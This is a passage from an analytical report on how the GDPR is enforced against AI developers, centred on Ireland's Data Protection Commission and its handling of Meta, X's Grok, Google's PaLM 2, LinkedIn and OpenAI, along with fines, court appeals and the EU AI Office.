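This comes to 36 months and 26 weeks, or three and a half years, excluding any appeal. It assumes that the Irish authority's first six weeks run from the day the complaint reaches Dublin, though the text is not quite clear on this. A dispute about the scope of the investigation would add about three weeks. Each further revised draft would add three and a half months, and the Procedural Regulation does not limit how many the lead authority can send.

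The WhatsApp case took about two years and nine months from the opening of the inquiry to the fine. With an extension, the Irish authority could have kept to the same timetable under the new rules.

AI developers release models much faster than this. According to Pesch, Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 and Llama 4 in April 2025. That is three new generations in 26 months, or about one every nine months. At that pace, a developer could release nearly five more generations before a complaint about one was decided. Even if the Irish authority used no extension and nobody objected, the case could take about 20 months, long enough for two new generations.

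A late decision would still have some effect. If a developer trains each new model on the same kind of data and relies on the same legal ground, a ruling on the first model also applies in substance to its successors. A fine can also be as large as it would have been earlier. But an order to retrain or withdraw the model loses most of its value, because the developer may have retired the model by then.

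### Objections to the new rules

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, published *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) soon after negotiators agreed on the text. It welcomed the deadlines and the new duty to end every complaint with a decision. Its main objection is that the lead authority, which it notes is normally Ireland's, keeps too much discretion. Authorities can withhold documents from complainants on broad confidentiality grounds and can settle cases early with the company. EDRi had wanted a joint case file that everyone involved could read. It also fears that if the new rules disappoint, governments will use that to argue for weakening the GDPR itself.

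The legislators defend their approach in the recitals. Companies facing large fines have a right to see the case against them and to protect their trade secrets, and a court might overturn a decision that ignored those rights. Early agreement on the scope should prevent disputes at the end, when they take the most time. The authorities will share an electronic file, and although complainants cannot open it, they will be able to comment on the preliminary findings.

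The defenders have the stronger argument on early resolution. The final text requires the authority to inform the complainant and gives that person four weeks to object, which addresses EDRi's warning that authorities could settle a case without hearing from the person affected. People could still miss the letter or be unable to judge whether the infringement has ended. The teacher, for example, could check what the chatbot now says about her, but not whether the developer has removed her data from the training set.

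The legislators can also defend the rule that late decisions stay valid, because a company could otherwise escape a fine by dragging out the case. But they could have pressed the lead authority to meet its deadlines without helping the company. The European Parliament had proposed letting parties sue a lead authority that missed its deadlines, according to its history of the law, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. Under the compromise, courts only have to consider delays when a complainant sues over an unhandled complaint.

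Parliament also wanted concerned authorities to be able to formally request that the lead authority open an own-initiative investigation, which needs no complaint. For AI developers, this may have been the more important proposal, because few people can tell that a model has learned from their data, let alone complain about it. The final text contains no such procedure. If Hamburg's authority suspects that a developer has trained a model unlawfully and nobody has complained, it can use Article 61 to ask the Irish authority to investigate, as it can today.

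## What the Irish regulator has done about AI

Other authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision if they think it misjudges the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for Google, Meta, X, OpenAI and many other companies that train AI models, but it does not appear to have published a final decision on how any of them trained a model. Most of its AI work has consisted of talks with companies, often before they launched a product.

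### Talks, inquiries and court orders

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its AI work from 2021 to 2025, describes supervision as voluntary talks with companies, separate from formal inquiries. A company planning a new product sends in its risk assessments and other documents, and the regulator's staff ask questions and make recommendations. The company can reject the recommendations, but it knows that the same regulator can open an inquiry.

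Under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can open an inquiry after a complaint or on its own initiative. If it finds that a company broke the GDPR, it can order the company to change or stop the processing, and fine it. The company can appeal, and a court may suspend the regulator's orders in the meantime. In November 2025, the Irish High Court suspended the regulator's order that TikTok stop transferring European users' data to China, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

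Section 134 of the same act lets the regulator go straight to the High Court for an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection, as DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains. This can stop a company within days, but the regulator has to persuade a judge.

### The regulator's own figures

Between 2021 and 2025 the regulator dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services. The Data Protection Commission (2026) names eleven of the companies in its summary of the AI report, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek is also on the list, although the Irish regulator was not its lead authority.

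AI made up 25% of the regulator's dealings with companies by May 2026, and 79% of those AI dealings concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI therefore accounted for about one in five of all the regulator's dealings with companies.

The most common problem was transparency, meaning what companies tell people about the use of their data. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision staff's "decisions" involved it. That word is misleading, because the charts in the regulator's report count issues cited in non-binding recommendations. Some companies said little for reasons they considered good. For example, a system that detects fraud works less well once fraudsters know about it. The regulator answered that a company must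 inform people before it processes their data, and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so.

According to the annual report, the regulator had 352 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025. The companies initiated 152 of them (43%), and the regulator initiated the other 200.

These figures are good evidence that the regulator is busy with AI and sees many products early. Its claim to a "unique regulatory vantage point" seems fair, since it is the lead authority for so many large developers. The figures are much weaker evidence that its work protects people, partly because a count of products gives the same weight to very different engagements. The annual report describes more than a year of exchanges with Meta about training a large language model. It also describes talks with Etsy, an online marketplace, about a customer-service chatbot,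 after which Etsy added a link to the chatbot's greeting screen and a passage on retention periods to its privacy policy.

The 72% figure is also hard to interpret. Companies may keep making the same mistake despite years of guidance, or a vague privacy notice may be the easiest fault to spot in a large set of documents and the cheapest to fix.

The split between 152 and 200 covers every topic, so it does not show who raised AI first. In the annual report's most detailed AI cases, Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI told the regulator about their plans. Relying on such notice works well for companies that give it, but a product that a company never mentioned and the regulator never noticed would not appear in any of these figures.

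### Meta's pause and restart

Meta told the Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content from adults in Europe, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The plan covered posts, photos and captions from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and users had until 26 June to opt out, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* reports.

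The regulator asked Meta to pause, and on 14 June, twelve days before the opt-out deadline, it announced that Meta had agreed. Hamburg's authority had supported the request. The pause applied across the EEA, although the regulator had not issued an order or opened an inquiry.

The pause lasted more than eleven months, during which the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Dale Sunderland, one of the regulator's commissioners, hoped the opinion would allow "proactive, effective and consistent Europe-wide regulation" and help with pending complaints. The Board's opinion in December left each authority to judge individual models.

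Meta sent the regulator new documents in February 2025. According to the annual report, it made these changes after the regulator's review:

- clearer notices, including notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and in every European country
- a longer notice period, and information on how to make all past posts private
- measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the training data and the model's answers

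The filters could reduce what the model learns or reveals about people. Most of the other changes made it easier to object, but Meta would still use the public posts of anyone who did not. Other authorities remained uneasy. On 22 April 2025, Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) of serious privacy concerns and noted that the plan covered past as well as future posts. Hamburg's authority considered the use of old posts unlawful.

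On 21 May the Irish regulator published a statement about Meta's improvements, and Meta started training six days later. Agence Europe's headline, *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025), described the statement as approval. But the regulator says in its annual report that it has not approved Meta's training or found it compliant. A year earlier it had warned that talks with it give no company "carte blanche or advance approval", a passage that the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran highlights.

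This distinction is legally sound, but it did little to limit the statement's effect. The Cologne court that refused to stop the training gave weight to the Irish assessment, even though the regulator had made no decision anyone could appeal.

Meta also had to report on how well its safeguards worked. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) gave October 2025 as the deadline. In its annual report, the regulator instead said it expected Meta's report once Meta had completed a training run with European data. The regulator had apparently not received it by the end of 2025, seven months after the training began.

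### X and the High Court

Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X processed the public posts of its users in the EEA to train Grok. The regulator then applied to the High Court under section 134. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), no lead authority in Europe had taken such a step before. On 8 August, the regulator announced that X had agreed to suspend its use of the data.

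The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that on 4 September X made the commitment permanent and the court struck out the case. The court proceedings had taken less than four weeks. The commitment was also firmer than anything supervision produces, because a company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks contempt proceedings.

But the undertaking covered only data that X had processed over about twelve weeks, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The judge did not have to decide whether X had broken the GDPR or whether it could train on public posts at another time and in another way. The complaints about AI training that Sunderland mentioned were still pending.

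### The inquiry into Google's PaLM 2

Eight days after the X case ended, the regulator opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, a language model that Google had released in 2023. The regulator is examining whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop the model, and whether it did so (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The GDPR requires this assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures against them, before high-risk processing.

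This is a much narrower question than whether the training was lawful. If the law required an assessment, the regulator mainly has to establish whether and when Google made one, and whether it was good enough. The regulator can do most of that from documents.

PaLM 2 was already out of date when the inquiry opened, because Google's AI products ran on its successor, Gemini (Fortune, 2024). A ruling could still matter for later models, because every developer would learn from it whether they must assess the risks to the people in a training set before training starts. But it becomes less useful as developers complete more training runs without it.

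The annual report for 2025 does not include the PaLM 2 inquiry in its list of large cross-border inquiries that concluded or reached a key stage that year.

### Two inquiries into X

In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to develop the Grok models, a practice it had challenged in court eight months earlier. It is examining whether the processing was lawful, whether X told users enough about it, and whether X could reuse posts for AI training when people had written them for other reasons. X has answered several rounds of questions, but the regulator was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

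The second inquiry concerns what Grok produces. Early in 2026, media reported that people on X could get Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. The regulator contacted X and, on 16 February, notified it of an inquiry (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The regulator is examining whether X had a legal ground for the processing, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. Grok was already producing nonconsensual deepfakes by the time of the inquiry (Chan, 2026, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*).

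| Inquiry | Opened | Last stage made public | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, risk assessment for PaLM 2 | 12 September 2024 | Opening of the inquiry | Nearly 27 months |
| X, training Grok on public posts | April 2025 | Gathering information at the end of 2025 | About 20 months |
| X, sexualised images made with Grok | 16 February 2026 | Opening of the inquiry | More than 9 months |

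No decision in any of these inquiries appears to be public. There may be progress that outsiders can't see, because a draft can circulate among the authorities for months before it becomes known. In the WhatsApp case, the regulator took two years to produce a draft. The PaLM 2 inquiry has already lasted longer, although its subject looks simpler.

### Talks before launch in 2025

LinkedIn told the regulator in March 2025 that it wanted to start training its own generative models on its European members' data in early November. The regulator raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive information and members under 18. LinkedIn then reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also improved its safeguards for minors and added filters for potentially sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups.

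In November, around the time LinkedIn was due to start training, the Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The regulator had again not given approval, but it said in its annual report that LinkedIn's changes had made further intervention unnecessary for the time being. LinkedIn had to report on its safeguards within five months of starting.

The LinkedIn talks took about eight months and changed what went into the model. LinkedIn agreed to use data from a shorter period, which makes the outcome for Meta harder to understand. The regulator's list of Meta's changes includes no such limit, even though the age of the posts was Hamburg's main objection. The difference may be justified, because a professional profile and a Facebook post from 2015 are different kinds of data, and the companies may have started from different plans. If the regulator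 had issued a formal decision, it would have had to explain its reasoning.

The regulator's talks with OpenAI in the same year were about ChatGPT Agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a table. OpenAI announced its plans for the product in February. The regulator read the risk assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product to see the safeguards. The changes the regulator describes are modest. OpenAI revised a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning there that users should monitor the agent. The product launched in the EU in July.

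The demonstration may have been more useful than the new wording, because a regulator that has watched an agent at work is better prepared to ask about the next one.

### Agents and private messages in 2026

An agent with access to somebody's email can read messages from other people, who have not agreed to this and probably don't know about it. If the company behind the agent then trains a model on what the agent has read, those messages can end up in the model.

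In November 2026 the regulator asked X to stop training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a report by POLITICO. Gerke describes the stop as provisional in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. As with the public posts in 2024, X had already used the data, and suspending training does not remove what a model has already learned.

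Several global technology companies had planned to train AI on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services. On 4 December the regulator announced that, after some weeks of talks, they had given "clear commitments" not to do so (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Several also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, though the regulator's talks on this and other issues continue.

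The regulator had told the companies that training on private communications intrudes seriously on both users and non-users and "is not compliant with the GDPR". Its statements on Meta and LinkedIn contained no such legal conclusion.

The commitments also have a weakness, because the companies remain unnamed, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes. Suppose a doctor in Lisbon emails a patient who has connected an agent to his inbox. The doctor cannot find out whether the agent's developer has made the commitments, and only the regulator can notice if the developer breaks them. The regulator could fix much of this by publishing the companies' names and the text of their commitments.

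### Early results or missing decisions?

A favourable reading of this record is that a single well-informed regulator obtained changes for all of Europe before any harm occurred. A critical reading is that private promises replaced public decisions that companies, complainants and other authorities could have contested.

The private-message commitments support the favourable reading best. The companies dropped their plans within weeks after the regulator objected. Two dozen authorities acting separately could hardly have managed this so quickly, and a formal inquiry would certainly have been slower. LinkedIn's case also supports this reading, because the company reduced its training data before training began. So does the first half of Meta's case, in which a request alone delayed training throughout the EEA for almost a year, whereas the temporary measure that Hamburg considered in 2025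 would have covered only Germany.

The favourable reading does not fit X's record well. The regulator went to court after X had processed users' posts for twelve weeks. It opened the inquiry into sexualised images after newspapers had reported on them, and it stopped the training on Grok Bot's data only once it was under way. The regulator's early warnings depend on companies sharing their plans and waiting for an answer, which the companies most likely to cause harm may be least willing to do.

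Meta's restart is the best evidence for the critical reading. At least two other authorities had publicly stated concerns, and one of them thought part of the training was unlawful, but the Irish regulator had prepared no draft decision for them to object to. The lack of a draft matters more since January 2025, when the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish regulator in its suit against the Board and held that the Board can order a lead authority to widen an investigation if other authorities object to its scope. The Board cannot use that power while a case stays in supervision.

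Complainants are also in a weak position. They can ask the Irish High Court to review a failure to investigate, but this is expensive and uncertain. The privacy group noyb brought such a case over earlier complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but withdrew it in January 2025 and had to contribute to the regulator's costs.

The regulator can fairly answer that its talks are less private than they look. It consulted the other authorities before it took its position on Meta's AI training. In a separate case, about Meta's use of facial recognition to detect fraudulent advertisements, it worked closely with the Polish authority, which had received complaints from people whose images appeared in such advertisements. It later shared Meta's report on the measure with other members of the Board. But consultation only lets the other authorities give an opinion, while objecting to a draft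 decision lets them force a vote.

The X case of 2024 falls somewhere in between. X gave its undertaking in open court, not in a private deal, and the regulator later opened an inquiry into the same practice. But the regulator waited about seven months to open it, and more than two years after the undertaking, Europeans still don't know whether X was allowed to train on their posts.

The three inquiries suggest that a formal decision would have come too late, though critics often assume it was an available alternative. If the regulator had only opened an inquiry into Meta's plan in 2024, Meta could have trained on European data while the inquiry went on. Even an order to stop might not have taken effect during an appeal, as TikTok's case shows.

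But the regulator did not have to choose between the two. Meta's pause removed the time pressure. It lasted more than eleven months, longer than the other authorities, the Board and the Irish regulator together took to settle the WhatsApp dispute once there was a draft decision. During the pause, the regulator could have opened an inquiry and sent out a draft decision on the contested questions, above all the use of old posts. It didn't have to wait for Meta to begin, because the GDPR allows an authority to issue a formal warning about processing that a company is still planning.

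Completing a case would have been difficult because the regulator had never produced a draft on AI training, the Board's opinion arrived only in December, and Meta might have refused to wait for the result. But even an unfinished case would have given Hamburg a procedure for objecting, and the Cologne court would have had more than a press statement to rely on.

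## Whether one regulator has the means and the will

Critics offer three explanations for why Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes so long to reach decisions, often without distinguishing between them. One is that the regulator has too few staff and too little money. Another is that Ireland earns so much from technology companies that its regulator is lenient with them. Some critics add that the companies chose Ireland because they expected leniency.

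Ireland's regulator may have too few staff, it may be lenient, or companies may have chosen Dublin because they expected leniency. Any of these could be true without the others. A regulator can be lenient even when it is well funded, and companies might have gone to Dublin for tax reasons and found a lenient regulator there by luck. A case that takes six years fits all three explanations, so it does little to decide between them.

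### Staff, budget and caseload

A lead authority's workload depends on which companies have their offices in its country, but its budget comes from that country's government alone. Article 52 of the GDPR obliges each member state to give its authority the resources it needs, without setting an amount or requiring other countries to contribute. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, 67% of the cross-border complaints it has received as lead authority since 2018 came through another country's authority.

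The other premise is that Ireland's funding has not kept up with the work. The regulator had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million for the year. The budget was €11.7 million in 2018, so it has grown a lot. But it rose by only about €1 million in 2025, while new cases rose by 45%. The regulator says that many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of their documents. It closed more cases than in 2024 and still fell behind:

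| In 2025 | Received | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 | 11,734 |
| Complaints that went to formal handling | 3,385 | 2,569 |
| Cross-border complaints with Ireland as lead | 315 | 208 |

The inquiries matter most for AI developers, because the regulator can impose large fines through them. At the end of 2025, the regulator had 87 inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border. It issued ten final decisions that year, and at that rate the open inquiries would take nearly nine years to finish. This estimate is crude because the regulator also issued 92 provisional decisions, some of which should soon become final. But six of the ten final decisions settled individual complaints, such as one about Patreon's late reply to a person's request for a copy of their data. Only one, against TikTok, concluded a large inquiry into a technology company.

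The companies have far more resources than the regulator. Google's Irish subsidiary alone employed more than 3,600 people when the CNIL examined it, twelve times the regulator's present staff. But whether a regulator can check what a company tells it is a better test than its size, because every regulator is smaller than the industry it supervises.

TikTok's case suggests that a regulator can struggle to check a company's account of its data. Throughout an inquiry that began in 2021, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China and that staff there only viewed it remotely. In April 2025, after the regulator had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, TikTok disclosed that it had itself discovered that some of the data had been stored on Chinese servers. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. An AI developer's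 account of what went into a training set would be at least as hard to check.

### Slow cases without a technology company

Cases against Irish public bodies don't seem to move any faster, though they should if Ireland's economic interests caused the delays. In October 2019 the regulator opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but the health service did not receive a draft decision until December 2025. A Dublin education board reported a data breach in November 2018, and the regulator decided that case in June 2025.

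The regulator did not have to consult other authorities in either case, and no multinational could threaten to leave the country. This is good evidence that much of the delay is unrelated to favouring technology companies. It doesn't prove that money is the problem, because poor management could cause the same delays. A government that wanted weak enforcement could also underfund its regulator, which would slow everyone's cases. The budget has grown since 2018, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

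### The Google location case

On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data. The decision concerned complaints dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Consumer organisations in several countries had questioned whether Google's use of the data was legal and whether it explained that use clearly enough. The regulator opened its inquiry on 4 February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2020), so the investigation and decision took more than six and a half years.

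The regulator examined three Google features over a period that ended in February 2020. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that two of them, Web & App Activity and Location History, breached the rules on lawfulness and fairness. For the third, Location Accuracy, Google could not show that it had complied. The regulator also found that Google had kept location data longer than necessary, and gave the company six months to make its processing comply. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies" that it had been revising since 2019.

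In France, the CNIL fined Google €50 million within eight months of the first complaint, then a record fine according to Simmons & Simmons' *Largest fine under GDPR levied against Google* (2019). The comparison is a little unfair to Ireland, because the French case concerned one step in setting up a phone and the CNIL did not have to send a draft decision to two dozen other authorities. But the cooperation procedure accounts for only months of the roughly six-year difference.

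The fine is the Irish regulator's fourth largest, and the regulator has three other inquiries into Google open, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). One is presumably the inquiry into PaLM 2. If that inquiry took as long as the location case, a decision would come in 2031.

### €4.5 billion in fines and €20 million paid

By the end of 2025 the Irish regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines under the GDPR. Google's fine brings the total to about €4.5 billion, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, or less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

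Irish law requires a court to confirm every fine before the regulator can collect it. A company has 28 days to appeal, and if it does, it doesn't have to pay until the appeal is over. Otherwise, the regulator applies to the Circuit Court, which normally confirms the fine. Google had challenged its €403 million fine by 9 November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

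Without an appeal, the procedure is reasonably quick. The Dublin education board accepted its fine of €125,000, and the Circuit Court confirmed it six months after the decision. This was the only fine the regulator collected in 2025. The board is a public body, and its fine went to the Irish treasury, which receives all the fines.

At the end of 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, Irish courts were still working out what kind of appeal a fined company can bring. The regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 over targeted advertising, and LinkedIn appealed the next month. In June 2025 the High Court directed that four preliminary questions be decided first, including how closely a court should review the regulator's decision and whether a company may introduce new evidence. The court heard argument on these questions in December but had not ruled by the end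 of the year.

Meta has tried to slow its cases down or contest them early. It persuaded the High Court to pause one appeal until the EU courts had ruled in the WhatsApp case, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2025. In another case, which stems from a user's 2018 request for his data, Meta went to court in December 2025 to challenge a preliminary draft of the regulator's decision.

The billions in fines remain unpaid mostly because of Irish court procedure, though critics sometimes cite them as proof that the regulator is lenient. The regulator imposed the fines and opposed Meta's request for a pause, but it cannot collect them until a court agrees. The delay still weakens the fines as a deterrent. If a court confirmed Google's fine after five years without adding interest, the company would gain about €70 million from the delay, assuming it could earn 4% a year on the money. Ireland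 could remove some of this benefit by making companies guarantee the sum while they appeal, as the Court of Rome did when it suspended OpenAI's fine.

### What happened to the TikTok orders

An order to stop processing data matters more to an AI developer than a fine does. Unlike a fine, the order takes effect unless a court suspends it.

On 30 April 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China. It ordered the company to suspend the transfers if it did not comply with the GDPR within six months. TikTok asked the High Court to put these orders on hold during its appeal. According to Matheson's *Raising the Bar*, TikTok argued that complying could cost it more than €1 billion, which is 34 times the regulator's annual budget.

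The High Court agreed to the pause in November 2025, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers and do what it could to speed up the appeal. The regulator took the matter to the Supreme Court and lost on 30 April 2026. According to RTÉ, the High Court had considered the risk to users limited and temporary and the damage to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify, and the Supreme Court let the pause stand for the short time left until the appeal judgment. The Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute* describes the pause as covering the fine too, but the regulator's account mentions only the orders.

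Mulcahy (2026) gave the main judgment in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* on 3 June. TikTok lost on most of its eleven grounds of appeal, and the judge upheld both findings of infringement. He held that a regulator can find a company in breach by identifying a gap in the company's own assessment of foreign law, without studying that law independently. This should help regulators with AI cases, because they could fault a developer's risk assessment or anonymity tests without repeating them.

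But the judge also found two errors in how the regulator had chosen its remedy, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had concluded, without explaining why, that TikTok's newer privacy measures did not justify a different approach. The judge therefore cancelled the orders and told the regulator to decide again what TikTok must do. He upheld the power to fine but left the amount for later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Mr Justice Mulcahy gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June. That day the regulator was reconsidering the transfer ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

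Fourteen months after the decision, the regulator had established that the transfers broke the law but had no order in force to stop them. It seems to have lacked the means more than the will. It had issued a demanding order and defended it up to the highest court, but lost the order partly because it had not given enough reasons.

A developer that had to withdraw an AI model could also claim losses that are hard to quantify. If the order concerned training, the developer might find it harder to argue that the risk to people is temporary, because removing their data from a trained model is difficult. The Supreme Court held that Irish procedural law determines when a court may suspend such an order, although the regulator acts on behalf of people throughout the EEA. A developer with its main establishment in another country might face a different test.

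### Does Ireland's economic interest make the regulator lenient?

This claim holds only if Ireland depends on the companies, that dependence influences a legally independent regulator, and the regulator's decisions are milder as a result.

In recent years ten companies, most of them US multinationals, have paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* describes a tension between hosting the technology giants and regulating them. This dependence creates a motive for lenient regulation, but it doesn't show that the regulator has been lenient.

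The best evidence of the Irish regulator's leniency comes from cases in which other authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board's binding decision on WhatsApp led to a fine several times what Ireland had proposed. Ireland's draft decision in a case against Meta included no fine, but the Board required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine ever. In cases that noyb brought on the GDPR's first day, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users justified personalised advertising, but the Board rejected that argument in December 2022.

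In the same decisions, the Board told the Irish regulator to investigate whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The regulator sued, arguing that a binding decision can settle disputes about a draft but cannot require a lead authority to investigate additional issues. It considered the order a threat to its independence, because the Board does not supervise national authorities the way a higher court supervises a lower one.

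The General Court dismissed the action on 29 January 2025 and ordered the regulator to pay costs. It reasoned that an authority's objection to a draft may concern the scope of the investigation as well as the findings. When the Board rules on such an objection, it can therefore tell the lead authority to widen the investigation, or carry out a new one, and produce another draft.

The regulator spent two years in court resisting an investigation of Meta, as critics can fairly point out. But its legal argument was serious, and a regulator with no sympathy for the company might defend its discretion just as stubbornly.

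Some evidence points against leniency. The other authorities accepted the TikTok decision, with its €530 million fine, without a dispute before the Board. In 2025 the regulator also fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a valid legal basis for processing facial scans for an identity card or stop processing them. This suggests that ministers do not control the regulator's decisions, though it could still share their view of what is good for the economy.

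On balance, the Irish regulator seems to have been milder than its peers in several large cases up to 2023. This could reflect Ireland's interests, or a cautious reading of the law by an authority that expects to defend every decision in court. The TikTok judgment shows that such caution has some justification.

### The dispute over Niamh Sweeney

Niamh Sweeney, who had earlier worked on public policy for Facebook in Ireland and for WhatsApp, became the regulator's third commissioner in October 2025. noyb objected that Ireland had chosen a former Big Tech lobbyist to police Big Tech, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about the selection process. The Irish government replied that the appointment followed an open competition.

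The appointment gives people in other countries good reason to ask when a commissioner must stand aside from a case, especially one about Meta. Under Article 53 of the GDPR, each member state appoints the heads of its own authority through a transparent procedure. Other countries have no say, even if the authority leads the supervision of companies that their citizens use every day.

The appointment is not evidence that any decision has been lenient. Sweeney is one of three commissioners, and a regulator needs some people who know how the companies work. Duball notes that the Google fine was the first major penalty since the third commissioner arrived. This is only slight evidence against the fear of a softer regulator, because the inquiry began in 2020 and did not concern a former employer of Sweeney's.

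### Why the companies are in Dublin

The forum-shopping argument holds only if companies had a real choice of country and the regulator's reputation influenced it. Ireland has many other attractions. Its corporation tax rate was 12.5% for two decades and is now 15% for the largest groups. It is an English-speaking member of the EU with a legal system familiar to American lawyers, and over twenty years thousands of people there have worked for technology companies.

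The dates when the older companies chose their European headquarters are strong evidence against forum shopping. Google set up its headquarters in Dublin in 2003, fifteen years before the GDPR began to apply. Nobody could have known then that the location would determine its privacy regulator.

But a company also decides which of its offices controls its users' data, and it can make that choice much later. Google transferred control the day after the French fine, but it had already been preparing the move, so the timing does not show that it wanted a lenient regulator.

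AI developers are the harder case because they arrived after it was widely known how the one-stop-shop worked. By the time OpenAI set up in Dublin, the Irish regulator had a reputation for slowness, which might appeal to a developer. But it had also issued the largest GDPR fines, so a company that only wanted to avoid fines would have had better options.

Low taxes and a lenient regulator would both draw companies to Dublin, so their presence there can't show which mattered. Amazon's choice of Luxembourg, another small country with attractive taxes, suggests that companies tend to choose a country for its taxes. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, the largest GDPR fine at the time, so a host country's economic interest in a company does not always protect that company.

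The incentive is a problem even if no company has acted on it yet. A government that wanted to attract developers could underfund its regulator without breaking any rule that other countries can easily enforce.

### If the developers moved to Lisbon

A hypothetical move to another country helps separate the faults of the rule's design from those of Ireland. If every large AI developer moved its main establishment to Portugal, the lead authority would be the Portuguese data protection authority, the CNPD. It has dozens of staff, while the Irish regulator has hundreds, even though Portugal has about twice Ireland's population.

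The shortage of staff would become much worse. The CNPD would have to investigate the developers for the whole EEA with money from Portuguese taxpayers, and it would receive complaints from every other EEA country. Portugal would gain jobs and tax revenue that it might hesitate to put at risk. The Portuguese government would choose the people in charge, and Portuguese courts would decide when to suspend an order. These weaknesses come from the one-stop-shop and would arise in any country that hosted the companies.

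Other weaknesses are specific to Ireland and would not carry over to a regulator elsewhere. They include the need for a court to confirm even undisputed fines, unsettled law on appeals, and waits of many years for decisions in finished investigations. Ireland could address all of these itself. It could also hire more staff and fund them through a levy on the supervised companies, as it already does for its media regulator. New deadlines for cross-border cases will put some pressure on Ireland from 2027.

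Abolishing the lead authority would not give national regulators the capacity to supervise AI developers. Portugal's data protection authority, the CNPD, can act quickly when the facts are simple. In March 2024 it ordered Worldcoin, a project that paid people in cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, to stop collecting such data in Portugal for 90 days. The lead authority, in Bavaria, finished its investigation almost nine months later. But Worldcoin scanned people in public places, so what it was doing was easy to observe. To judge how a developer trained a language model, the CNPD would need specialists to examine the records of a company that might have no office in Portugal.

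Splitting the work among national regulators suits cases that are cheap to investigate, such as a missing privacy notice or an unreported breach. Cases about how a model was trained are expensive, which is a good reason to investigate each model only once. It does not follow that the country where the developer has its office should pay for the investigation alone.

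## Central supervision by the AI Office as the alternative

Under the *AI Act*, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, wherever the developer has its European headquarters. The country hosting the headquarters therefore does not bear the cost of investigating these models. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's one-stop-shop in place, so the AI Office and the Irish data protection authority can both supervise a developer with its European headquarters in Ireland.

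### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. A system is a product people use, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and it may be built on a general-purpose model.

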